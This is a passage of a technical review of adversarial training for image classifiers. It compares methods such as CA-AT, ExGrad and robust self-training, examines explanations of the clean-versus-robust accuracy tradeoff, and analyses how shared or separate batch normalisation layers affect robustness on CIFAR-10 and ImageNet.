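With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the right-hand side is at most a constant times ε², so doubling the budget quadruples the upper bound on μ. The actual conflict could grow more slowly or not at all. The approximation is also less reliable for larger perturbations, where the conflict should matter most.

To check the theorem, Xue and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten ones from twos, a problem simple enough that they could compute the worst perturbation exactly. They gave the two losses equal weight and raised the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The conflict grew almost quadratically, while clean and robust accuracy both fell. The conflict may not have caused the drop in accuracy, however, because a larger budget also makes the task harder, which could lower accuracy on its own.

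Their remedy, CA-AT, adapts gradient surgery, a technique for networks that learn several tasks at once. The developer picks a target γ for the cosine of the angle between the update and the clean gradient. For each batch, the training program then does one of two things:

- If cos φ is at most γ, it adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one for the sum to reach the target angle.
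- If cos φ is above γ, it uses the clean gradient alone.

This rule heavily favours the clean loss. At γ = 0.8, the setting in most of their CIFAR-10 tests, the update is always within 37 degrees of the clean gradient. In the two-weight example, the program would add 3.33 times the clean gradient and arrive at (1.33, 1). With a step of 0.1, the clean loss falls by 0.13 but the adversarial loss rises by 0.17. The clean loss falls and the adversarial loss rises whenever the original gradients are more than about 127 degrees apart. When they point in nearly the same direction, the update doesn't use the adversarial gradient.

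Xue and colleagues report that the rule improved both clean accuracy and robustness, although one would expect it to raise the first and weaken the second. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 86.59%, compared with 82.39% for joint training at equal weights, and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 74.42%, compared with 47.03%. They also report gains on both measures when they fine-tuned large pretrained networks on pictures of birds and dogs.

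The PGD figure overstates the CA-AT network's robustness. Under AutoAttack, the same network scored 35.17%, which is 39 points lower. The corresponding gap for the adversarial-only baseline in the ExGrad experiments was about 4 points. Accuracy under PGD also barely changed when the attacker's budget quadrupled to 32/255, remaining at 70.33%. Both results suggest that PGD lacked a useful gradient to follow, as with the CIFAR-10 defence that Croce and Hein tested.

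Xue and colleagues address this concern with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and CA-AT beat joint training on it. But their undefended network kept 70.3% accuracy under the same attack, so it was too weak to separate robust networks from fragile ones. Their clean accuracies also vary without explanation. Joint training of a ResNet-18 at equal weights reached 82.39% in the main comparison but 76.27% in the Square Attack comparison.

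The best evidence for CA-AT comes from a targeted version of AutoPGD, which pushes pictures towards chosen wrong labels. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the CA-AT network scored 53.56% and the jointly trained one 53.27%, so CA-AT may have gained about 4 points of clean accuracy without becoming less robust to that attack. At a budget of 1, it scored 1.5 points lower than joint training. The CA-AT paper's CIFAR-10 tables give no AutoAttack score for joint training. Training with a smaller budget may do about as well as CA-AT. Ding and colleagues' network, trained with a budget of 4/255, was almost 4 points more accurate than CA-AT on clean pictures and under 2 points less robust, although it was wider and was tested against different attacks.

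### ExGrad

Xue and colleagues look at the angle between gradients, while Ye and colleagues measure how a step along each gradient changes the network's outputs on adversarial images. Their method, ExGrad, builds on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a defence that perturbs both the weights and the image. AWP shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the adversarial loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

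For each batch, ExGrad works as follows:

1. It makes adversarial pictures with ten steps of PGD.
2. It computes three gradients: one on clean pictures, one on adversarial pictures, and one on adversarial pictures with AWP's shifted weights.
3. From the original weights, it takes a small trial step along each gradient in turn, a tenth of the normal size, and then restores the weights.
4. After each trial step, it measures how the margin on the adversarial pictures has changed. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so a positive margin means a correct answer.
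5. It finds the mix of the three gradients with the best predicted margins, giving most weight to pictures with small or negative ones, and updates the network with that mix.

The three coefficients must add up to 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares cannot exceed a radius R. They need not be positive. The clean coefficient can go as low as −0.12 when R is 0.8, −0.33 when R is 1.0, and −0.53 when R is 1.2.

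ExGrad mostly subtracted the clean gradient. At R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was negative in 58.4% of batches in the first pass through the data, and the share soon approached 100%. At R = 1.0, the coefficient averaged −0.326 in the saved networks, almost the lowest value allowed. The calculation in step 5 rewards only margins on adversarial pictures, so a negative coefficient means that the clean gradient was a poor way to improve those margins compared with the other two. It does not mean that the clean gradient is bad for clean accuracy.

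The results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs of a WRN-28-4 at a budget of 8/255, were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

At the smallest radius, ExGrad's clean accuracy was 1.1 points higher than AWP's, and its robustness was about the same. The 0.18-point difference under AutoAttack is smaller than the variation between runs. At larger radii, accuracy under PGD rose, while clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy both fell. ExGrad measures its margins on images perturbed by PGD, and a larger radius allows it to fit that attack more closely.

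ExGrad's effect on clean accuracy varied with the dataset and the network. At R = 0.8 on CIFAR-100, ExGrad beat AWP by 3.8 points in clean accuracy and by 1.75 points under AutoAttack. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 0.8 points lower than AWP's. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial-only training had the highest clean accuracy, at 75.86% compared with 73.53% for ExGrad. Each pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with ExGrad as with AWP.

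Ye and colleagues also fixed the clean coefficient at several values and let ExGrad choose the other two, with R = 1.0:

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |

Clean accuracy fell with every reduction in the coefficient, so here too, giving the clean objective more weight improved clean accuracy. The paper reports no AutoAttack scores for these runs, so it is unclear how much of the PGD gain is real robustness.

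### Why a negative coefficient can still lower the clean loss

The network can keep learning from clean pictures while ExGrad subtracts the clean gradient, because the other two gradients may point partly in the same direction. Suppose that the clean gradient is (1, 0), the adversarial gradient is (0.5, 1) and the AWP gradient is (0.4, 1.2), with coefficients of −0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The update is then

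−0.3 · (1, 0) + 0.6 · (0.5, 1) + 0.7 · (0.4, 1.2) = (0.28, 1.44)

Its component along the clean gradient is 0.28, which is positive, so a small step still lowers the clean loss. Without the subtraction, the component would have been 0.58 and the loss would have fallen more.

Ye and colleagues tracked this component as a fraction of the clean gradient's length, in one training run for each radius. Over the last 50 of 200 passes through the data, it averaged 0.732 at R = 0.8, 0.270 at R = 1.0 and 0.145 at R = 1.2. It was negative, meaning that the update worked against the clean loss, in 0%, 0.92% and 22.28% of batches, respectively. Clean accuracy also fell as the radius grew. The size of the updates does not explain the decline, since clean accuracy still fell from 83.81% at the smallest radius to 79.92% at the largest when they rescaled every update to the length of AWP's.

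These measurements are also evidence about how often the gradients conflict. At R = 0.8, the limits on the coefficients prevent the adversarial and AWP coefficients from being negative when the clean coefficient is. The update can then have a positive component along the clean gradient only if the adversarial gradient, the AWP gradient or both have a positive inner product with it. Late in that run, the update had such a component in every batch in which ExGrad subtracted the clean gradient, so at least one of the two robust gradients was helping to lower the clean loss, even though the finished networks had much lower clean accuracy than an undefended one.

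## Accuracy loss that comes from the data and the sample size

Clean accuracy could fall even if gradients never conflicted. Even if training always found the classifier with the lowest possible joint loss, that classifier might make more mistakes on clean images than an undefended one, because the patterns that best predict the label may also be the easiest for an attacker to alter. Some researchers think this loss is permanent. Others attribute it to a shortage of training images and expect it to shrink as datasets grow.

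### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* contains a simple model in which the loss is unavoidable. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

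A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the noise cancels out when a classifier averages many of them. The average of d features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the mean is three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η can shift each weak feature against the label, moving its mean from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then gives the right answer only 0.13% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06, far too little to flip a strong feature whose values are +1 and −1. If p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs.

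Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. They proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

The factor of 19 comes from two kinds of input that no classifier can tell apart. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like a clean input from the other class with a wrong strong feature. A classifier that labels one correctly must mislabel the other. Correct strong features are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

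The joint objective can be worked out by counting errors instead of using cross-entropy (the 0-1 loss). The two classifiers then have these losses:

weak features: α · 0.0013 + (1 − α) · 0.9987

strong feature: α · 0.05 + (1 − α) · 0.05 = 0.05

The weak-feature classifier has the lower loss only when α is above about 0.951. At equal weights its loss is 0.5, ten times that of the strong-feature classifier. Minimising the equally weighted loss therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost 5 points, even with no normalisation layer or optimiser involved.

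No other classifier has a lower joint loss when clean and robust error are weighted equally. If the clean error δ is below 5%, the robust error is at least 1 − 19δ, so for any α below 0.95 the lower bound on the joint loss falls as δ rises towards 5%. If the clean error is above 5%, the robust error is at least as high as the clean error, so the joint loss is also above 5%.

Which classifier is better also depends on the size of the attack budget. At a quarter of the budget above, the weak-feature classifier keeps 93.3% accuracy under attack and does better than the strong-feature classifier on an equal mix of the clean and adversarial objectives.

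The model doesn't explain one earlier result. Its best classifier is the same at α = 0.5 and α = 0, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the jointly trained network was 5.2 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the network trained only on the adversarial objective. Real images may contain features of many strengths, and α may then affect how many of them a network uses. The difference could also come from the training process, which the model leaves out.

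### Non-robust features in real images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard datasets are full of non-robust features, which they describe as "highly predictive, yet brittle". In their best-known experiment, they perturbed pictures towards a wrong label and trained a new network on them with those wrong labels. A picture of a dog, for example, might be perturbed towards "cat" and labelled "cat". The new network classified ordinary, correctly labelled pictures well, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes a companion experiment, in which ordinary training on a dataset with only robust features produced a robust network.

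Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, looked for such features in the pixels of CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them. Removing the top 512 of the 3,072 directions left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% accuracy. Training on only the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance, gave 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A small perturbation can overwrite directions with so little variance, so a robust classifier cannot use them.

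In another test, they dropped directions 17 through 512 and kept the rest. Ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. The top 16 directions hold about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached only about 43% accuracy.

Non-robust features do not alone determine how much clean accuracy a robust network must lose, because the network might get the same information elsewhere in the image. Some adversarial examples may not involve non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. Removing a blind spot takes away no useful information, so it need not reduce clean accuracy.

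### Clean errors from too few examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that an adversarially trained network can correctly label 100% of its CIFAR-10 training pictures, both clean and under attack. On test pictures, their network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for an undefended network. The perfect training accuracy shows that gradient conflict did not stop the network from learning the clean training pictures, but conflict could still have steered it towards a solution that works less well on new pictures.

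Their explanation is that a robust predictor can be more complicated than an accurate one and so need more examples. They built a case in which the inputs are mostly whole numbers and the correct function is a staircase, flat around each whole number. At the whole numbers, the staircase coincides with a straight line. Ordinary training on a few points finds this line, which is correct for almost all inputs. Robust training has to make the function flat around every training point, and the resulting steps are badly wrong at whole numbers missing from the training set. As the training set grows to include them all, the robust predictor's error falls to that of the ordinary one and eventually below it. The loss is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and the extra error comes from the shortage of data.

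Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found the same effect in linear regression. Their example, with the numbers changed for convenience, shows how it arises. Each input is a list of three numbers, and the target is the first plus the third, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). The three numbers vary independently around zero, and the second has ten times the variance of the first. The training set has one input, (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Robust training adds a perturbed copy, (1, 1, 0), also with target 1. Many sets of weights fit these data, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

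| Training | Weights | Expected squared error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original input only | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Original input and perturbed copy | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 |

The perturbed copy has the right target, and the correct weights fit it exactly. Adding it still raises the clean error, because the smallest weights that fit it give equal weight to the first two numbers. The mistaken weight of 0.5 on the second number adds a lot of error because that number varies so much. If both numbers had a variance of 1, adding the copy would lower the error from 1 to 0.5. With three independent training inputs, only the correct weights would fit, and the error would be zero with or without the copy.

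### Robust self-training

The 2020 paper shows that unlabelled data can repair this error. Robust self-training, which other teams had introduced to improve robustness, works in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures.
2. Use its predictions as labels for a large set of unlabelled pictures, and train a second network on both sets with a clean loss and a robust loss.

In the linear example, unlabelled inputs show that the second number varies more than the first. Among the weights that fit both training inputs, robust self-training selects those whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary predictor's. The resulting weights are roughly (0.91, 0.09, 1), and the clean error falls to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in linear regression with noiseless targets and unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher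 clean error than ordinary training. The method's robust error also equals its clean error.

They then tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and a WRN-28-10:

| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial-only | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Undefended, self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
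| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

When both models were trained with the extra images, the gap in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, and robust accuracy also rose. A good part of the original loss therefore came from a shortage of data, though the experiment can't show whether more images would remove the rest.

How the network uses the unlabelled images also seems to matter. Another method used the same images only to keep the network's outputs stable under attack, without a clean loss on predicted labels, and had a clean accuracy of 83.2%.

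### The distance between classes

If pictures of different classes were closer together than the perturbation budget allows, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training pictures with different labels, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Their datasets included SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones.

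| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy pictures, and Restricted ImageNet also had a few. Half the distance between classes is what matters for robustness, because if classes are at least 2r apart, a picture that moves by less than r is still nearer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r.

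Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy is not inherent in these datasets. They note that the distribution in the Tsipras model fails their separation condition because normally distributed features are unbounded, so the classes overlap. They also acknowledge that they measured image samples, not the underlying distribution.

That caveat weakens their reply considerably, because a sample from the Tsipras model would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes differ in each feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and their ℓ∞ distance is the largest of these differences. Among 50,000 inputs, the closest pair from opposite classes would be a little over 4 apart, about 70 times the budget of 0.06. Yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on that distribution.

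Human vision is a better argument that such a classifier exists. Raghunathan and colleagues, as well as Prach and Lampert, observe that small perturbations don't change what a person sees. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the brittle features that networks use.

Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, training has to find it from a limited number of pictures. The adversarial-only network that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.84% clean accuracy on its training pictures and 83.51% on test pictures, compared with 100% and 93.81% for an undefended network. They then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage memorising. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose to 85.20% and robust accuracy barely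 changed. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose from 91.68% to 93.05%, and robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose by 3.7 points.

They also ran the second stage of robust self-training on labelled images alone, which amounts to ordinary joint training. On SVHN, with dropout and twice the weight on the robust loss, clean accuracy was 95.19%, 1.5 points below the undefended network with dropout. Robust accuracy was 2.7 points below adversarial-only training with dropout. Since the training images were the same, some of the loss in clean accuracy must have come from how the networks learned from them.

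### More data and larger networks

These explanations differ on whether more data would remove the accuracy loss. In the Tsipras model, the loss remains even with unlimited data, but in the examples of Raghunathan and colleagues, it disappears. Prach and Lampert proved that removing it might take an impractical amount of data.

The construction resembles the Tsipras model, except that a perfect robust classifier exists. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction needs only 23 features. Twenty-two of them are +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule maps each combination to a label. The last feature is tiny, and its sign always gives the label. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. A robust classifier cannot rely on it and has to learn the rule, but the training set covers at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. Averaged over all possible rules,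 robust accuracy is at most 50.6%, barely better than guessing. A network that ignored the tiny feature would do equally badly on clean inputs until it had been trained on most of the combinations.

Another hypothesis is that the accuracy loss depends partly on the size of the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, build on the idea that a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can nudge many features at once so that their interference adds up. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units. Joint training with equal weights reduced the overlap, and the undefended networks had about twice as much interference on average. If robustness requires less overlap, a network of a given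 size can store fewer features and may lose clean accuracy.

| Explanation | If the dataset grows | If the network grows |
|---|---|---|
| The best features are non-robust | Loss remains | Loss remains |
| Too few examples | Loss shrinks, perhaps very slowly | Little change once the network fits its training data |
| Too little room without superposition | No clear change | Loss shrinks |

Older evidence on dataset size is contradictory. Tsipras and colleagues trained on subsets of several datasets and found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean accuracy between adversarially trained and standard networks narrowed with more images. On all of MNIST, their adversarially trained network was at least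 as accurate as the standard one, which they attribute to a better choice of starting weights. Neither team could go beyond the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the claim that the gap would eventually close is an extrapolation.

More recent experiments also suggest that data matters, at least for robustness. Prach and Lampert trained networks that can guarantee, for some predictions, that no perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 will change them. With total computation held constant, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised the share of test images with a correct, guaranteed prediction by about 5%. More computation on the same images helped much less. The trend continued when they added generated images. However, a scaling study they cite concluded that matching human performance under ℓ∞ attacks would take an unreasonable amount of computation with current techniques.

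Prach and Lampert's results give less support to the idea that networks are too small. The same kind of network could fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly with guaranteed robustness, but did much worse on test images. One architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy, depending only on the loss function. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but expect larger networks to help once there is much more data. In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly and could not alter it, so its effect on clean accuracy remains a conjecture.

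In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that unlabelled data also close the gap for two classes with normally distributed inputs. In this setting, the difference between the lower bounds on clean and robust error grows with the number of input values d, and a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d is enough to remove it. Their practical method uses altered copies of the training images instead of new images, so the theorem doesn't directly cover this method.

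Their experiment also suggests that some clean accuracy is lost without any gain in robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images whose predicted label an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing or removing the perturbations on those images changed the network's clean accuracy but had almost no effect on its robustness. Weakening the perturbations on the remaining images made the network much less robust.

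## Shared and separate normalisation layers

Clean and adversarial images can also affect each other through shared batch normalisation layers. Several teams blamed this sharing for the poor balance between clean and robust accuracy and gave each kind of image its own layers. In most of the experiments below, however, sharing reduced robustness more than clean accuracy.

### Removing clean images from training

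In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille tested how clean images affect adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-152 against 30-step PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 16/255, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. They started with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and equal weights on the two losses, then removed the clean images in steps of 20% while keeping all the adversarial ones. An undefended network reached 78.9% clean accuracy.

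| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10 PGD steps | Robust accuracy, 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| None | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

With the equal mix, the network lost less than 1 point of clean accuracy. Removing every clean image raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by 18.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 15.7. However, robust accuracy did not rise steadily and was lowest with 60% of the clean images.

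Under the ten-step attack, however, the network trained on the equal mix appears more robust, scoring 3.7 points higher than the one trained without clean images. The difference between short and long attacks was even larger when Xie and Yuille used only five PGD steps in training. The jointly trained network then had 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.5% accuracy under ten steps, but 0.0% under 2,000 steps, where the adversarial-only network still scored 35.9%.

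### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille suggested that clean and adversarial images come from two domains, meaning distributions with different statistics inside the network. A shared batch normalisation layer has to estimate one mean and one variance for the mixture, and the network fails to learn a representation that suits both. On this view, removing the clean images helps because the layer then estimates statistics for only one distribution. Yu and colleagues also distinguish two distributions, but they think the harm arises at the decision boundary.

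To test the idea, Xie and Yuille used a design from AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial images to raise clean accuracy. Clean and adversarial batches had separate batch normalisation layers but shared the convolutional filters, which extract the features. Using its clean layers, the network reached 79.3% clean accuracy, 0.4 points above the undefended network. Using its adversarial layers, it reached 38.3% robust accuracy under a 2,000-step attack, 0.9 points below adversarial-only training.

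These two results come from different settings of the network. Separate layers recovered the robustness when the network used its adversarial layers, but clean accuracy in that setting was only 64.4%, compared with 78.0% for the network with shared layers.

Group normalisation did better. It computes the mean and variance from groups of channels within one image, so clean and adversarial images never share statistics. Joint training with it gave a single network 67.5% clean accuracy and 39.0% robust accuracy, with no setting to choose. Clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with adversarial-only training using batch normalisation, and robust accuracy was almost the same.

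In another test, Xie and Yuille took the adversarial-only network and retrained only the batch normalisation layers on clean images. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the undefended network. The filters learned from adversarial images had therefore captured much of what a classifier needs for clean ones. In the reverse test, filters learned from clean images gave 0% robust accuracy, even after the normalisation layers were retrained on adversarial images.

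Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, also linked robustness to these statistics. They replaced the running averages stored during training with the mean and variance of the current test batch. For a small CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. This suggests that mismatched statistics can do harm when the stored averages come from clean images, but it does not show that mixing clean and adversarial statistics during training causes the same problem.

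### Statistics and affine parameters

Separate layers give clean and adversarial images their own normalisation statistics and their own affine parameters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested these two changes separately in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses and a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the table, "branch" means the set of statistics or parameters used at test time.

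| Normalisation | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared layer | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Separate layers, adversarial branch | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Separate layers, clean branch | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Separate affine parameters only, adversarial branch | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Separate statistics only, adversarial branch | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
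| Separate statistics only, clean branch | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |

Separating only the affine parameters or only the statistics restored most of the robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the affine parameters matter more. The difference is under 2 points at 8/255 but much clearer at 16/255, where AutoAttack accuracy in the adversarial branch was 23.43% with separate affine parameters and 10.64% with separate statistics.

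The last row is the best compromise in the table. It beats the shared layer on clean accuracy and AutoAttack, and is only about 3 points less robust than fully separate layers. But at 16/255 the same branch scored 0.00% under AutoAttack, so the advantage may be limited to small budgets. The paper gives one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs.

### Robustness that PGD overestimates

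With the shared layer, clean accuracy was 5.3 points higher than with the adversarial branch of the separate layers. Robust accuracy was 1.6 points lower under PGD-10 and 39 points lower under AutoAttack, so testing only with PGD would have missed most of the loss in robustness.

The same thing happened at 16/255, where the shared network had 93.70% clean accuracy, close to the 94.0% of an undefended ResNet-18. Its accuracy was 29.86% under PGD-10 but only 0.48% under AutoAttack, so it had gained almost no real protection.

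These results cast doubt on an exception that Xie and Yuille made to their hypothesis. They reported that shared batch normalisation was safe at smaller budgets such as 8/255, and cited work that found it safe on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 meets both conditions, yet AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 7.03%.

The PGD figures that Tsipras and colleagues reported for their jointly trained networks could be inflated in the same way.

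It is unclear why PGD misses so much. The network may learn to recognise traces that the training attack leaves in an image and handle those images separately. It could then label both clean and PGD images correctly and still fail on other perturbations. This would resemble label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues found with one-step attacks. Xie and Yuille cite several studies in which a classifier learned to tell adversarial images from clean ones, so such traces probably exist. Neither Xie and Yuille nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether a jointly trained network relies on these traces.

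### The cross-over test

If mixed statistics harm the network, statistics taken entirely from the wrong kind of image should be at least as harmful. In the first of two tests of this, Zhang and colleagues trained only on the adversarial loss but normalised the adversarial images with the mean and variance of clean ones. The clean images affected the weights only through these statistics. Robustness was about the same as with ordinary adversarial-only training.

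In the second experiment, they used joint training with separate layers at 16/255, but swapped the statistics used to normalise clean and adversarial images. The branch trained on adversarial images had 59.56% clean accuracy and 22.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 61.84% and 22.51% without the swap. A network with a shared layer had only 0.48% under AutoAttack. If clean statistics work for adversarial images, a blend of clean and adversarial statistics seems unlikely to be the cause of this failure.

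### A flaw in the earlier visualisation

Xie and Yuille supported the two-domain hypothesis with a plot showing that the running means and variances in 20 channels differed clearly between the clean and adversarial layers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two branches also had different affine parameters, which affect the statistics of every later layer.

A normalisation layer rescales each channel to a mean of 0 over the batch and then adds a shift b, so the channel's output has a mean of b. If b is 0.2 in the clean branch and 0.6 in the adversarial branch, the next layer receives different averages even when both branches process the same images.

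Zhang and colleagues therefore applied the same affine parameters to clean and adversarial images and recomputed the statistics, which removed most of the gap. A large gap returned when they applied the two different sets of parameters to the same images.

A similar plot in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) has an even larger problem, because it compares one network trained on clean images with another trained on adversarial images. All their weights differ, so the plot cannot show how much of the difference comes from the images.

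Zhang and colleagues also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size, 16/255, in an undefended ResNet-18. Both shifted the means and variances by about the same amount, but the noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to 0%. This shift therefore does not explain why adversarial images are much harder to classify than noisy ones.

This weakens but does not refute the first step in Yu and colleagues' argument, that clean and adversarial inputs follow different distributions. Two distributions can have similar means and variances and still differ in other ways.

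In tests on trained networks at 8/255, combining the adversarial affine parameters with the clean branch's stored statistics cut AutoAttack accuracy from 46.19% to 9.16%. But when Zhang and colleagues recomputed the clean-image statistics with the adversarial affine parameters in place, accuracy was 46.55%. With the clean affine parameters, accuracy was near or at zero whichever statistics they used. The statistics therefore have to match the affine parameters, but they can come from clean or adversarial images.

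### The two-task hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues suggest that joint training gives the network two tasks, accuracy on clean images and resistance to attacks, and that separate normalisation layers help because they give each task some parameters of its own. If this is right, task-specific parameters in other layers should also help.

In one experiment, researchers kept a single shared set of normalisation layers but gave the network two final linear layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the adversarial output layer had 60.72% clean accuracy and 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the clean output layer had 91.43% and 1.30%. Separate normalisation layers gave a similar split, but their robust branch was about 6 points more accurate under AutoAttack. In other research, adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters for each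 kind of input, have worked about as well as separate normalisation layers.

They also kept every layer shared and added a consistency loss. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0.48% to 23.60%, so the network can become robust without separate parameters, but clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%.

The two-task hypothesis fits these results better than the two-domain hypothesis, but it is vaguer. It does not predict how much clean accuracy a robust network must lose or which layers the tasks can safely share. Zhang and colleagues did not measure gradients, so their experiments do not show whether the tasks compete through gradient conflict.

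### Layer normalisation and vision transformers

Many newer networks do not use batch normalisation. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics within one image. Instance normalisation does the same, but separately for each channel. If mixed batch statistics caused the loss of robustness, networks with these layers should avoid that loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, training each network jointly, once with shared affine parameters and once with separate ones. For batch normalisation, the "separate" results use fully separate layers.

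| Network and normalisation | Shared: clean accuracy | Shared: AutoAttack | Separate, robust branch: clean accuracy | Separate, robust branch: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, batch | 93.70% | 0.48% | 61.84% | 22.51% |
| ResNet, layer | 75.12% | 11.80% | 62.56% | 16.90% |
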